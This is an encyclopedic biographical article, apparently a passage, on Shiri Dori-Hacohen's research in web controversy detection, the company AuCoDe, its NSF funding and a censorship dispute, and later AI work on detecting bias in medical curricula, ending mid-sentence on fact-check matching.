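# Shiri Dori-Hacohen: from controversy detection to AI risk

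## Education and doctoral research on detecting controversy

Shiri Dori-Hacohen is a computer scientist and an assistant professor in the School of Computing at the University of Connecticut (UConn), where she leads the Reducing Information Ecosystem Threats (RIET) lab. She trained in information retrieval, the study of how to find relevant documents in large collections, as search engines do. In her doctoral work on controversy detection, she studied how to classify automatically whether a topic, web page or post is controversial. She has since worked on misinformation, bias in medical information and the risks of AI.

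Dori-Hacohen published her first paper on controversy in 2013 and completed her PhD at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in September 2017. By 2020 she was chief executive of AuCoDe, a company she founded to detect controversies online; she now chairs its board. In a 2022 paper, she and B. S. Bucknall treated current AI as a possible existential risk factor, a condition that makes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential more likely without itself being the catastrophe. In a 2025 paper, she and her co-authors urged researchers to stop treating artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks) as the goal of their field.

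### From Haifa to Amherst

Dori-Hacohen earned a B.Sc. (cum laude) and an M.Sc. at the University of Haifa, according to the University of Connecticut's *E-Hub Participating Faculty* page. In an early paper on string matching, which she signed S. Dori, she and Gad Landau showed how to build an Aho–Corasick automaton, which finds every occurrence of a list of words in one pass through a text. Their construction takes time proportional to the total length of the list, even when the alphabet is a large range of integers.

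She worked in industry after her master's degree and later returned to university for a doctorate. Develomentor's podcast page *Dr. Shiri Dori-Hacohen* (2020) lists Google, Facebook, Answers.com and The Motley Fool among her employers but gives no dates.

She earned a second master's degree and her PhD at UMass Amherst, where she worked in the Center for Intelligent Information Retrieval. James Allan supervised her and chaired her committee, which also included W. Bruce Croft, Laura Dietz, Justin Gross and David Jensen. Jensen was also a co-author, as were Myungha Jang and John Foley from the center. She and Allan wrote with Elad Yom-Tov about searching for controversial subjects. She also co-founded Women in Information Retrieval, a mentoring group for researchers in the field. Webis' *Shiri Dori-Hacohen* lists a 2016 report, "Women in IR", that she wrote with Dietz, Elinor Brondwine and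 Ellen Voorhees.

### Why a search engine might flag controversy

Dori-Hacohen's doctoral research began with a shortcoming of search engines. *Detecting Controversy on the Web* (Dori-Hacohen and Allan, 2013) gives the example of people who search for "Issels Treatment" and find a convincing website for a cancer immunotherapy. Unless they already know to look, they do not learn that the American Cancer Society considers the treatment unproven and possibly harmful. The wording of a query can have a similar effect. Her dissertation, *Controversy Analysis and Detection* (2017), points out that asking about the advantages of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine brings up completely different results from asking about its dangers.

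She hoped that a warning would encourage critical literacy, the habit of evaluating a source instead of simply trusting it. She cites a 2003 study by B. J. Fogg and colleagues in which only 11.6% of users mentioned bias when they judged a website's credibility, while 46.1% mentioned how the site looked. She was also concerned about the "filter bubble", Eli Pariser's name for the way search engines and social media tailor results to a person's past behavior and so show people mostly what they already believe. Yom-Tov had found that adding results from the opposing side to politically polarized searches led people to read more diverse opinions, and more news in general.

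The evidence on filter bubbles was mixed, and Dori-Hacohen acknowledged research suggesting that online personalization had not made them worse. The case for a warning does not depend heavily on this, because someone reading about Issels Treatment could benefit from one even if the search engine did not personalize its results.

She and Allan imagined putting a notice at the top of a page: "This webpage represents one of several perspectives on a controversial topic." Before displaying the notice, software has to decide whether the topic is controversial.

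### The web classifier

Dori-Hacohen doubted that strongly opinionated language would reveal which pages were controversial, because film reviews are full of opinion without being controversial, and many partisan pages use a neutral tone. She concluded that the evidence had to come from outside the page.

Wikipedia has such evidence. It keeps the full edit history of every article, and disputes leave traces there. Ordinary web pages have no comparable record, which is why, as *Improved and Robust Controversy Detection in General Web Pages Using Semantic Approaches* (2018) notes, methods that rely on one platform's features do not generalize. Dori-Hacohen's solution was to find Wikipedia articles on the same topic as the page and borrow their record. This is a form of k-nearest-neighbor classification, in which an item takes its label from the k labeled items most similar to it. The full procedure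 has six steps:

1. **Query.** The program picks out the ten most frequent words on the page, ignoring stop words (words such as "the" that occur everywhere), and sends them to a commercial search engine, limiting the search to Wikipedia.
2. **Neighbors.** It keeps the top k articles. Dori-Hacohen tried every value of k from 1 to 20, and also no limit.
3. **Scores.** Each article receives three controversy scores, all of which other researchers had devised. D records whether editors have placed a "dispute" tag on the article's discussion page. C is a statistical estimate between 0 and 1, which draws on such things as the article's length and its number of anonymous editors. M measures edit wars. For each pair of editors who have undone each other's changes, it takes the smaller of their two edit counts on that article; it then adds up these numbers and multiplies the sum by the number of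 editors involved.
4. **Aggregation.** For each kind of score, the program takes either the average or the maximum across the neighbors.
5. **Threshold.** If the result exceeds a cutoff, the program labels the page controversial. Dori-Hacohen set the cutoffs for C and M using Wikipedia articles that people had labeled.
6. **Vote.** The program can rely on one score alone or combine the three labels, for instance by majority.

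The 2013 version was a proof of concept in which human judges rated the Wikipedia articles. In *Automated Controversy Detection on the Web* (2015), Dori-Hacohen and Allan replaced those ratings with the D, C and M scores, which made the system fully automatic.

No data set existed for the problem, so they built one. They started from 41 Wikipedia articles, some clearly controversial ("Abortion") and some clearly not ("Mary Poppins"), and used the titles as search queries. After filtering, the searches produced 377 web pages. Annotators rated each page's topic on a four-point scale from clearly controversial to clearly non-controversial. They fully agreed on only 65.1% of the 344 pages that more than one person rated. Annotators also rated 1,761 of the 8,755 neighboring Wikipedia articles and judged 16% of them controversial.

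The researchers used 248 of the web pages to choose settings and held back 129 for testing, 49 of them controversial. The table gives the main test results from the dissertation. Precision is the share of flagged pages that were controversial, and recall is the share of controversial pages that the system flagged. F0.5 combines the two and gives more weight to precision, which Dori-Hacohen and Allan preferred.

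| Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of Wikipedia articles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Fully automatic (M score, 8 neighbors, maximum) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Sentiment classifier | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Coin flip | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Call every page non-controversial | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 0 |

The sentiment classifier did badly because it detected sentiment on nearly every page. It flagged about 90% of the pages as controversial, so its results were close to those of a program that flags every page.

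The automatic system clearly beat the baselines, but it was still well short of the accuracy a search engine would need to show its warnings to the public. Its figures imply that it flagged 49 of the 129 test pages, 31 of them correctly, and missed 18 controversial ones, so more than a third of its warnings would have been wrong. It classified about 93 pages correctly, against 80 for the baseline that labels every page uncontroversial. Dori-Hacohen reported no statistically significant difference between the automatic system and the version with human ratings. A test of only 129 pages could have missed a modest difference, though the two versions were only about one page apart.

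Her group soon found a better method. In the 2016 paper *Probabilistic Approaches to Controversy Detection*, Jang, Foley and colleagues, including Dori-Hacohen, objected that the classifier could handle only topics that Wikipedia covers, and that finding neighbors for every page was slow. Their alternative compares the probability of a page's words in texts about controversies with their probability in text generally. They collected the texts about controversies by searching Wikipedia abstracts for the word "controversy".

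They compared the methods by area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a method ranks a random controversial page above a random non-controversial one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The new method scored 0.856, and the best version of the neighbor method scored 0.743. Scores depended heavily on the choice of search word, with "scandal" giving 0.721 and "saga" exactly 0.5.

### Controversy in neighboring articles

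The web classifier assumes that controversial topics cluster together. Dori-Hacohen tested this directly on Wikipedia, using 34,469 pairs of linked articles that people had labeled. She shuffled the labels 1,000 times while leaving the links in place, and found that linked articles shared a label more often than they would by chance (p < 0.001).

Dori-Hacohen, Jensen and Allan used this pattern in their 2016 paper *Controversy Detection in Wikipedia Using Collective Classification*. A first classifier estimates how controversial an article is from its editing statistics alone. The system then selects the articles with the most similar text from those that link to or from the original article, and applies the same classifier to them. A second classifier combines the original article's statistics with a summary of the estimates for these neighbors.

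On their main data set of 1,926 articles, AUC rose from 0.692 for articles in isolation to 0.800 with up to 300 similar neighbors in each direction. Choosing similar neighbors instead of random ones helped most when there were few neighbors. With ten in each direction, similar neighbors gave an AUC of 0.762 and random ones 0.718, but with 300 the gap shrank to 0.01.

The new method compared less favorably with other researchers' methods. On a separate set of 480 articles, its best accuracy was 74.4%, about the same as the 75% of a 2007 method. A classifier that analyzed how editors collaborate had reached 84%. The 2016 paper claimed that the new method outperformed earlier work, but it left out that classifier as impractically slow and hard to reproduce. The dissertation included the classifier and described the new method as comparable to earlier work.

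### Contention: controversial to whom?

All these systems treat controversy as a property of the topic alone. That is awkward for a subject like climate change, where scientists say there is no controversy and the public visibly disagrees. In *Is Climate Change Controversial?*, Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan (2017) proposed measuring contention, a narrower concept defined as the probability that two randomly chosen members of a population hold conflicting stances on a topic, such as for and against.

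Suppose a population Ω contains k groups, G₁ to Gₖ, each holding a different stance on topic T, and a further group G₀ with no stance. If each person holds at most one stance and all the stances conflict with one another, then

P(c | Ω, T) = Σ 2·|Gᵢ|·|Gⱼ| / |Ω|²

where the sum runs over every pair of different stances and leaves out G₀. The 2 is there because the two people can be drawn in either order. The highest possible value is (k − 1)/k, so the authors multiply by k/(k − 1) to put every topic on a scale from 0 to 1.

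With two stances, the chance of drawing a conflicting pair from a population is at most one half, so normalization multiplies it by 2. A 52 to 48 split gives a chance of 2 × 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.499, or 0.998 normalized. A 90 to 10 split gives 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, or 0.36 normalized.

People without a stance lower the score quickly, because both members of the pair must have one. For the 2016 US presidential election, contention between the two main candidates was 0.89 among voters. Counting the estimated 41.1% of eligible voters who did not vote reduced it to 0.31.

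Contention can vary greatly with the population chosen. In the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, 51.9% of UK voters chose to leave, and contention among everyone who voted rounds to 1.00. In Gibraltar, where 95.9% voted to remain, it was 0.16. Pew Research Center surveys show the same effect when scientists are compared with the public on evolution. Among members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 98% said that humans and other living things had evolved over time, which puts contention at no more than 0.08. Among US adults, 31% said that living things had always existed in their present form, and contention was far higher.

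A group's contention score does not depend on which side has the majority. In the same surveys, 68% of the scientists thought it was safe to eat food grown with pesticides and 69% of the public thought it was unsafe, so the two groups have almost the same score even though their majorities disagree.

Contention also does not reflect whether a dispute matters. An online poll about "The Dress", a 2015 photograph that some people saw as white and gold and others as black and blue, had a contention of 0.88. Dori-Hacohen and her co-authors therefore suggested that controversy has at least one more dimension, such as importance, and perhaps also how firmly people hold their views, but they gave a formula only for contention.

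These examples show that the measure is sensible, but they are a weak test of it, since the scores follow arithmetically from the vote shares. The dissertation contains a harder test. Dori-Hacohen adapted contention to Wikipedia by counting two editors as in conflict when each had undone the other's work, with an adjustment for the chance that either was a vandal. She then compared the result with the older M score:

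- In classifying about 2,400 labeled Wikipedia articles, two versions of contention had AUCs of 0.628 and 0.624, and M had 0.630.
- In classifying web pages, both versions had an accuracy of 0.59, against 0.74 for M and 0.62 for calling nothing controversial. They did slightly better than M on F1, which weights precision and recall equally (0.57 against 0.54).

Vandalism remained a problem for both measures. One version of contention ranked the article on WrestleMania XXIV, a wrestling event, as the 16th most contentious in all of Wikipedia. This suggests that contention clarified what controversy means but did not make it easier to detect.

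### Limits and ethical questions

Dori-Hacohen acknowledged the formula's simplifications. It assumes that each person holds one stance, but some people saw the dress in both color combinations. It also treats every pair of positions as equally opposed, which makes little sense when opinions lie along a spectrum. She also cautioned that normalization may make it harder to compare topics with different numbers of stances.

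The ethical questions were harder, and she left most of them open. Some disputes, such as the one over abortion, depend on moral judgment. Others have a factual answer, but a false claim is also popular, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. A classifier that only detects controversy can't distinguish between the two kinds. Taken literally, the proposed notice would label a pediatrician's vaccine advice "one of several perspectives", which could make the false claim seem more respectable.

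She saw risks in whatever a search engine did. Showing pro-anorexia opinions beside information on treatment might nudge someone toward harm. Listing everything without comment lets quack cures circulate unchallenged, and demoting some views could amount to censorship. It was also unclear who should decide that a topic is controversial, since users in Israel and Iran may each regard as fact something the other considers false. She had not established that users would want to see opposing opinions or that a warning would help them, and she listed studies of how people respond to such warnings as future work.

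## AuCoDe, the company built on controversy detection

Dori-Hacohen began turning her research into a business more than a year before she finished her doctorate. On April 7, 2016, she won first place and $35,000 in the UMass Innovation Challenge, a business-plan competition for students and young alumni, according to her research center (CIIR, 2016). Each of the six finalists presented an idea for three minutes, then answered questions from investors, lawyers and entrepreneurs for twelve minutes.

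Isenberg School of Management's *Innovation Challenge 2016 Winners Offer Innovative Marketable Ideas* (2016) describes the original plan, a service that would be free to consumers and developers. Companies that wanted to track their public image would pay for it, and social media and news outlets would license it. The plan did not mention finance. Dori-Hacohen said the service would help people detect false information and work out whether they were seeing only one side of a story. Her classifiers could not tell true claims from false ones, so they supported only the second aim.

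She founded Automated Controversy Detection, Inc. (AuCoDe) the same year, according to UConn Today's *Dori-Hacohen joining UConn School of Engineering, transitions to CSO* (2021). In a Secret Tel Aviv (2017) notice for a January 2017 talk, she wrote that she had "recently founded a startup" to put the research to practical use. UConn Today names two co-founders. Julian Lustig-Gonzalez, a serial entrepreneur, handled finance, and Keen Sung, who had worked in computer science and cognitive neuroscience, ran research and development. Dori-Hacohen was chief executive and still did technical work, but she told Develomentor that her "main role is to raise money". When she left for UConn in 2021, Lustig-Gonzalez succeeded her, and she became chief scientific officer and chair of the board.

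### The university's patent

The University of Massachusetts owns the patent that came out of the research. The inventors are Dori-Hacohen, Allan, Foley and Jang. The provisional application dates from October 6, 2016, eighteen days before Jang, Foley and colleagues published their language-model method, and the US patent office granted the patent on March 16, 2021. The US government has certain rights in the invention because National Science Foundation (NSF) grants supported the work. AuCoDe later advertised its detection tool as "patented", presumably under an arrangement with the university.

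Dori-Hacohen, Allan and colleagues (2021), in *Methods for Automated Controversy Detection of Content*, set out the same language-model method and give three ways to pick a controversial subset from a large collection of documents: choose Wikipedia articles with high controversy scores, choose documents that contain a telltale word such as "dispute", or choose documents that contain words from a prepared list. The program then estimates how probable each word w is in controversial text:

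P(w | L_C) = Σ f(w, d) / Σ |d|

Here f(w, d) is the number of times word w occurs in document d, |d| is the document's length, and both sums run over the controversial subset. The same calculation over the whole collection gives P(w | L_NC), which is a reasonable approximation for non-controversial text as long as controversial documents make up a small part of the collection.

From these word probabilities the program works out how probable a new document D is under each model, and it flags the document if

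log P(D | C) − log P(D | NC) > α

The cutoff α can account for how rare controversial documents are. If one document in five is controversial, the odds against are four to one, so by Bayes' rule a document is more likely controversial than not only if its words are more than four times as probable under the controversial model as under the non-controversial one. The method is faster than the neighbor method, which mattered because the product AuCoDe set out to build next had to follow the news in real time.

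### Why finance came first

By 2018 AuCoDe was planning to sell a controversy signal to financial institutions as "alternative data", investors' term for information that supplements traditional research. In Hedge Fund Law Report's *A Fund Manager's Roadmap to Big Data*, Emmett Kilduff, who runs the data company Eagle Alpha, lists consumer transactions, geospatial imagery and sentiment as the most popular kinds among hedge funds.

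Investors could already buy sentiment data, so AuCoDe needed to offer something different. Its grant summary (NSF, 2018) cites research showing that sentiment analysis cannot detect controversy. If a company's political statement delights half its customers and angers the rest, average sentiment might look neutral, and an investor might want to know about the dispute before a boycott started.

Another reason to begin with finance, according to the summary, is that results there are highly quantifiable. AuCoDe could check against financial data whether its signal reduced risk or increased returns, whereas measuring whether a warning had made someone a more critical reader would be much harder. The company presented finance as a proving ground. It named crisis management, defense and advertising technology as other possible markets, and presented a tool for ordinary users as a social benefit.

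Larger companies were interested in the same idea. In December 2018, S&P Global applied for a patent on predicting how controversies affect a company, and it received the patent one week after the University of Massachusetts received its own (Bang, Lu and colleagues, 2021, *Controversy detection, impact assessment and impact prediction based on social media data*). KDnuggets' *Spotting Controversy with NLP* (2020) reports that Refinitiv Labs, part of a financial data company, was building a classifier for environmental, social and governance controversies. Refinitiv started from BERT, Google's open-source language model, and trained it further on 715 million words from the Reuters archive. This suggests that AuCoDe had identified a real market but would have to compete with firms that already had financial clients and large archives.

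### The NSF awards

Most of AuCoDe's known funding came from NSF's Small Business Innovation Research program. The Phase I award (number 1819477) paid $225,000 for a feasibility study from June 15, 2018, to March 31, 2019. The Phase II award (number 1951091) ran from May 1, 2020, to October 31, 2022, and paid for new algorithms and for applying the signal to financial data.

The size of the second award is uncertain. NSF's awards portal lists it at $742,421, which would bring the total to $967,421. The Federalist, a conservative online magazine, puts Phase II at just over $940,000 and the total at just under $1.2 million in *U.S. Government Gave $1 Million To AI Startup That Helped Blacklist Companies*. In June 2021, UConn Today reported that AuCoDe had received more than $1 million from NSF, which fits the higher figure better. NSF may have added about $200,000 to the original award, and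 the portal may show only the original sum, but neither source confirms this.

### Squabble, Squint and Detoxify

AuCoDe's main classifier was called Squabble. *Squabble* (Dori-Hacohen, Brondwine and Gollehon, 2019), a paper presented at a news retrieval workshop in Paris in July 2019, describes it as an "efficient, scalable controversy classifier". Customers would have seen its results in a dashboard called Squint. AuCoDe's final report to NSF, as quoted by The Federalist, says the two products showed how controversial and toxic social media content was, along with a "stance score" for a person or company. The quoted passages give no accuracy figures or investment results, so they do not show whether Squabble improved on the university's classifiers or whether the signal helped anyone invest.

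The public could not use either product, but AuCoDe released a free browser extension called Detoxify. According to AuCoDe's *DETOXIFY*, a user names a topic to avoid, lists words associated with it and chooses an emoji to represent it. When one of those words appears in a post on Facebook, Twitter or the old version of Reddit, the extension blurs the post and puts the emoji on top. The user can skip the post or unblur it.

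Detoxify relied on keyword matching, which is much simpler than controversy detection. It would miss a post that discussed the topic in other words and blur one that used a listed word in another sense. Its purpose was also nearly the opposite of that of the warning Dori-Hacohen had imagined as a student. She had wanted to alert people to perspectives they were missing, while Detoxify helped them see less of what upset them. That could be valuable to someone avoiding a painful subject, but a user could just as easily hide political opinions they disagreed with.

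### From controversy to misinformation

AuCoDe's description of its purpose changed over these years. The 2018 grant summary was about controversy and mentioned "fake news" only as background. The goal in the Phase II summary was to detect "controversy and disinformation", and by 2021 the company described itself as a detector of "controversies and misinformation". On its website, as quoted by The Federalist, the company went further and said it used machine learning "to stop the spread of misinformation online".

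This was harder than the task she had built the classifiers for, because it requires a way to establish what is true. Disinformation is even harder to identify, because it also depends on whether the person spreading a falsehood knows it is false.

The company's most visible work on misinformation concerned Parler, a social network popular with conservatives. Parler worked much like Twitter, but researchers had studied it far less, according to *Temporal Analysis of Misinformation on Parler* (2023). Kumarswamy, Singhal and Nilizadeh write in *Causal Insights into Parler's Content Moderation Shift* (2023) that Parler had little moderation at first.

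In January 2021, the month of the attack on the US Capitol, AuCoDe published a preliminary analysis of 672,000 comments by 291,000 Parler users. The Federalist quotes AuCoDe's conclusion that there was "a plethora of misinformation driving a desire for action". The company also reported that Parler did little to moderate bots, which left "enormous potential" for disinformation campaigns.

The quoted passages do not explain how AuCoDe decided which comments were misinformation, or how it knew that misinformation was causing the calls for action. People who already wanted to act may have been more willing to share false claims. The data set also had only about 2.3 comments per user, which is little evidence for judging whether an account is a bot. AuCoDe was more cautious about bots, describing an opportunity for disinformation campaigns without claiming to have found such a campaign.

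### Moderation as a protection for speech

In 2021, Dori-Hacohen, Sung and two other colleagues at the company defended content moderation in *Restoring Healthy Online Discourse by Detecting and Reducing Controversy, Misinformation, and Toxicity*, a two-page position paper for SIGIR, the main conference on information retrieval. They argued that unmoderated platforms can silence people too. Hate speech drives members of marginalized groups out of discussions, and trolls make it difficult to discuss anything complicated. As trust declines, people become afraid to express opinions that their own community does not share. Communication researchers call this a "spiral of silence", because each person who stays quiet makes the opinion look rarer, which discourages others from sharing it.

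Their main example compared Parler with ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Parler advertised free speech and did not remove hate speech, yet reporters found it heavily biased and full of misinformation. ChangeMyView had strict rules, and researchers had found that it supported productive discussion. The position paper says that transparent rules and enforcement reduced toxicity and increased participation.

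The comparison shows that strict moderation and open discussion can coexist, but it is weak evidence that moderation caused the difference between the two communities. People who join ChangeMyView have already agreed to hear opposing arguments, and Parler attracted a very different group of users. A forum with a single purpose can also enforce rules that would be hard to apply across a whole social network.

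Dori-Hacohen and colleagues acknowledged that heavy moderation has limits and that fair policies are hard to write and enforce. They also warned that efforts against misinformation can backfire when people see them as censorship. They did not trust large platforms to solve the problem alone, because companies that depend on advertising have little incentive to do so. They called instead for partnerships between universities, businesses and nonprofits. AuCoDe had a commercial interest in this argument, since the paper listed it among the businesses working on the problem.

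### The censorship charge

In November 2023 The Federalist accused NSF of paying AuCoDe to attack free speech. The magazine claimed the grants supported technology for "starving online companies of ad revenue" and cutting them off from the financial system. It saw political bias in the Parler analysis, arguing that a company sincerely worried about misinformation would have investigated Facebook, which it said played a much larger part in discussion of the Capitol attack. It also objected that a video accompanying the position paper drew on a report from the Global Disinformation Index, a British organization that gave advertisers lists of sites it accused of spreading disinformation.

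The article does not show that AuCoDe censored anyone. It does not identify a company that AuCoDe blacklisted or a post that a platform removed at AuCoDe's request, and citing the Index's report does not mean AuCoDe helped compile the Index's lists. Detoxify changed only what its own users saw. The article includes no response from AuCoDe, and the position paper, published two years earlier, answers only the general claim that moderation is censorship.

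The finance product raises a more serious concern. If banks and investors had used AuCoDe's scores to reduce their exposure to controversial companies, a business could have lost funding because people disagreed about something it had lawfully said, even if it was right. But the article gives no evidence that a financial institution used the scores this way.

Aaron Terr of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, discussed NSF's misinformation grants in general with the Daily Caller News Foundation, another conservative outlet. He said that funding research does not in itself violate the First Amendment, though he found it "troubling" that taxes paid for censorship technology. He said the government would violate the Constitution if it used the technology to regulate speech or forced platforms to use it, and he thought this could plausibly happen.

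In The Federalist's *After Trump’s Election, Several NSF-Funded Censorship Tools Go Missing* (2025), an NSF spokesman said that the agency "plays no role in content policies nor content regulations". He was answering questions about a separate NSF program, and the article does not mention AuCoDe. NSF later terminated a number of misinformation grants, but AuCoDe's funding had already ended in 2022. Indicator criticized the terminations, arguing that the projects could not have threatened free speech.

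### Did AuCoDe close?

The Federalist also reported that AuCoDe had closed in May 2023, citing an unnamed "source close to the company". Consistent with that date, the magazine found that the company's website was defunct by November and that its YouTube channel, which had nine videos and three subscribers, had posted no videos for eight months.

But UConn pages still describe Dori-Hacohen as chair of AuCoDe's board. Both accounts could be accurate if the company stopped operating without formally dissolving, or the pages may be out of date. A dissolution filing would settle the question, but The Federalist does not cite one.

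## The University of Connecticut and the RIET lab

Dori-Hacohen joined UConn in August 2021 as a tenure-track assistant professor of computer science and engineering. The university recruited her through a "cluster hire", a program for hiring several professors with strengths in one area. UConn Today reports that entrepreneurship was the first area it chose. Her record as a startup founder was part of her appeal. She expected the post to let her continue her research on controversy and disinformation while AuCoDe put it into practice.

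University of Connecticut pages still listed her as an assistant professor in September 2026. The pages are undated, so they may not show a recent promotion.

### From controversy to threats

She founded the RIET lab at UConn. On its website, the lab says it studies the threats of disinformation, "weaponized controversy", the erosion of trust online and offline, and botnets, which are networks of automated accounts controlled by one operator. The lab does not define weaponized controversy, but the phrase suggests a dispute that someone deliberately inflames to divide people.

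Studying threats is a much broader task than her doctoral research, which only detected and measured disagreement. It also requires knowing who is driving a dispute, whether they are acting together and what harm they are doing. This is rarely clear from the text of a web page, so the lab planned to look for malicious actors with methods from cybersecurity and graph theory, the mathematics of networks.

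The University of Connecticut's list of Dori-Hacohen's publications includes papers on medical bias and fact-checking, but none on botnets.

### Fairness via AI

In *Fairness via AI* (2021), Dori-Hacohen, Montenegro and colleagues explained the reasoning behind the medical work. Most research on fairness in AI tries to remove bias from AI systems. They argued that this approach is limited because systems that learn from an unequal society will keep picking up its inequalities. They proposed using AI to reduce unfairness in society itself, starting with health information.

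They coined the word "bisinformation" for biased information, which can be true or false. For example, a lecturer may accurately say that an illness is more common in one racial group but leave out causes such as poverty or discrimination, which can lead students to assume a biological difference. Other bisinformation is false, such as the "salt gene" hypothesis, a discredited genetic explanation for high blood pressure among Black Americans. Dori-Hacohen also saw a link to her work on contention, because controversy varies between populations, and she and her co-authors suspected that a model of biased and false health information would also have to account for them.

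They claimed that this was a more effective use of research effort than conventional fairness work, but offered no evidence. Conventional work is also still needed, because a program that looks for bias learns from people's judgments and has to be checked for biases of its own.

NSF and Amazon funded the idea as BRIMI (Bias Reduction in Medical Information), which the RIET Lab announced in March 2022 in *Announcing BRIMI*. UConn's award was $392,994, according to Healthcare IT News' *NSF and Amazon award $1M for healthcare AI integrity*. In *FAI*, a summary of the project, Dori-Hacohen promised bias-reduction tools for medical schools, a Twitter bot to flag bad medical claims, and guidelines on which biased or false claims to tackle first.

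A companion grant from the National Board of Medical Examiners covered teaching materials. In a poster that shares the position paper's title, *Fairness via AI*, Dori-Hacohen, Pagoto and colleagues reported that AuCoDe was building the models for that part.

### Bias in a medical curriculum

The work on teaching materials led to a 2024 paper by Chiman Salavati of UConn, Song and colleagues, *Reducing Biases towards Minoritized Populations in Medical Curricular Content via Artificial Intelligence*. The paper used two years of material from the University of Washington School of Medicine, comprising 509 files and 12,647 pages. Roberto Montenegro, a physician at Seattle Children's Hospital and the University of Washington with expertise in sociology, drafted the labeling guidelines and trained the annotators, who were all at least fourth-year medical students.

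At least two annotators reviewed each piece of content and tried to resolve their disagreements through discussion, failing to agree on only 73 excerpts. They marked 4,105 excerpts, and the researchers counted 1,116 of these as biased with respect to sex, gender, race, ethnicity, age or geography. The researchers then added 4,391 unmarked sentences that mentioned a social group, as examples of unbiased text.

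The "biased" group also included statements that the annotators would have accepted with a proper citation and statements they could not agree on. One excerpt is advice to doctors to suspect esophageal cancer in anyone over 40 with new trouble swallowing solid food, and the annotator only asked whether this is a medical fact for that age group. The classifiers therefore learned to find statements that someone should check. That suits a tool whose output goes to an expert reviewer, but the results do not measure how well the classifiers recognize bias itself.

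The researchers adapted DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, in several ways. They trained one classifier to detect any bias and six to detect one type each. An ensemble flagged an excerpt if any of the six did, and a multi-task model learned all the tasks together. The baseline was an older method that represents each word as a fixed list of numbers. The table gives results for detecting any bias when training included all the unbiased examples.

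| Method | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single general classifier | 0.504 | 0.812 | 0.923 |
| Ensemble of six classifiers | 0.232 | 0.936 | not available |
| Multi-task model | 0.624 | 0.479 | 0.869 |
| Baseline | 0.263 | 0.454 | 0.709 |

The AUC of 0.923 is high, but about half of the general classifier's warnings were wrong. The amount of reading saved is a more useful measure for a screening tool. At these rates, an expert using the classifier to screen all 8,496 excerpts would need to read about 1,800 of them and would find roughly 900 of the 1,116 that deserved attention. With the ensemble, the expert would find about 140 more but would have to read about 4,500 excerpts.

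Performance also varied by type of bias. The classifier for sex bias had an AUC of 0.951, and the one for geography had 0.896. Gender bias was difficult to detect in practice, with a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 0.74. The researchers did not split excerpts from the same document between the training and test sets, which makes the figures more trustworthy, but every document came from one school.

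Searching for unbiased examples by group name can turn up irrelevant text, because a word like "white" can describe a patient or a kind of tissue. *Towards Fairer Health Recommendations* (2024), which Dori-Hacohen co-wrote, used word sense disambiguation, which identifies a word's meaning from its context, to choose examples.

### Inappropriate language

The annotators had also marked wording they considered inappropriate, whether or not the statement was accurate. Salavati, Song and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Detection of Inappropriate Language in Medical School Curricula*, trained classifiers to find six kinds:

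- **Gender misuse:** gendered words such as "women" in statements about populations, where the guidelines prefer terms for sex or anatomy.
- **Sex misuse:** calling an individual patient "a female" instead of "a woman".
- **Age language misuse:** vague terms such as "older adults" in place of an age range.
- **Exclusive language:** phrases such as "both males and females" that leave out other people.
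- **Non-patient-centered language:** "diabetics" instead of "patients with diabetes".
- **Outdated terms:** "mental retardation", for example.

With the fullest set of acceptable examples in the training data, a general DistilBERT classifier had a precision of 0.652, a recall of 0.846 and an AUC of 0.943. BioBERT, a model trained on biomedical text, caught more cases (recall 0.898) but raised more false alarms (precision 0.568). A single model that predicted all six kinds together had the highest precision, 0.786, but missed a third of the cases.

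Separate classifiers for each kind of language benefited most from the additional acceptable examples. The AUC for non-patient-centered language rose from 0.727 to 0.910. Age language remained hard to classify, with a precision of only 0.379.

The researchers also gave large language models a description of the task and a few examples. Two Llama models flagged every excerpt, which gave them perfect recall but a precision of 0.179. GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.550, barely better than guessing. Salavati and colleagues concluded that small models trained specially for this task were much better at it.

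That conclusion is doubtful because the prompt appears to contain an error. All six of its examples, as printed in the paper's appendix, are labeled as inappropriate language, but the explanation beside each one indicates that the language isn't inappropriate. For "alcoholic hepatitis", the explanation is that "alcoholic" refers to the disease and not to a person. The same six excerpts appear elsewhere in the paper as examples of text that should *not* trigger a warning. If the researchers used the prompt as printed, they taught the large models to flag acceptable text. The error may be only a misprint in the appendix, but models that flag everything are what one would expect from such a prompt. GPT-4o is also several generations old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

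The labels also reflect one team's view of good usage. Many doctors would see nothing wrong with "older adults", and conventions change, so another school might need to relabel the data before using the classifier. The researchers intended it to assist human reviewers and opposed using it to punish teachers. They left testing with real reviewers to future work.

### Biased claims on Twitter

BRIMI's plan was mainly about online information, where the published evidence is weaker. *Towards Detecting Cascades of Biased Medical Claims on Twitter* (Tiderman, Sanchez Mercedes and colleagues, 2023) drew on the BRIMI grant. Fabricio Murai was a co-author, and the team thanked Dori-Hacohen and Salavati for their contributions. They selected medical claims from more than six million tweets that mentioned both gender and mental health, scored the claims for bias, and compared the top tenth ("biased")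 with the bottom tenth ("unbiased"). Among claims that reached 100 retweets, the median time to do so was 145 minutes for the "biased" group and 822 minutes for the "unbiased" one.

The bias classifier was trained on medical school materials, and the team could not check its accuracy on tweets. It scored one of the team's two example tweets, a blunt assertion that there are only two genders, as likely biased, and the other, a technical sentence about RNA in sperm, as unbiased. People would probably share the first tweet faster whether or not it was biased, so the classifier may partly have separated popular arguments from scientific prose.

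### Matching posts to fact-checks

The lab's misinformation work does not rely on software to decide what is true. In claim matching, people check the facts, and software finds an existing fact-check that applies to a new post.

Michael Shliselberg of UConn and Dori-Hacohen entered a 2022 competition called CheckThat!, in which each tweet matched exactly one of about 14,000 claims that fact-checkers had already reviewed. Shliselberg and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *RIET Lab at CheckThat! 2022*, describe a system with two stages:

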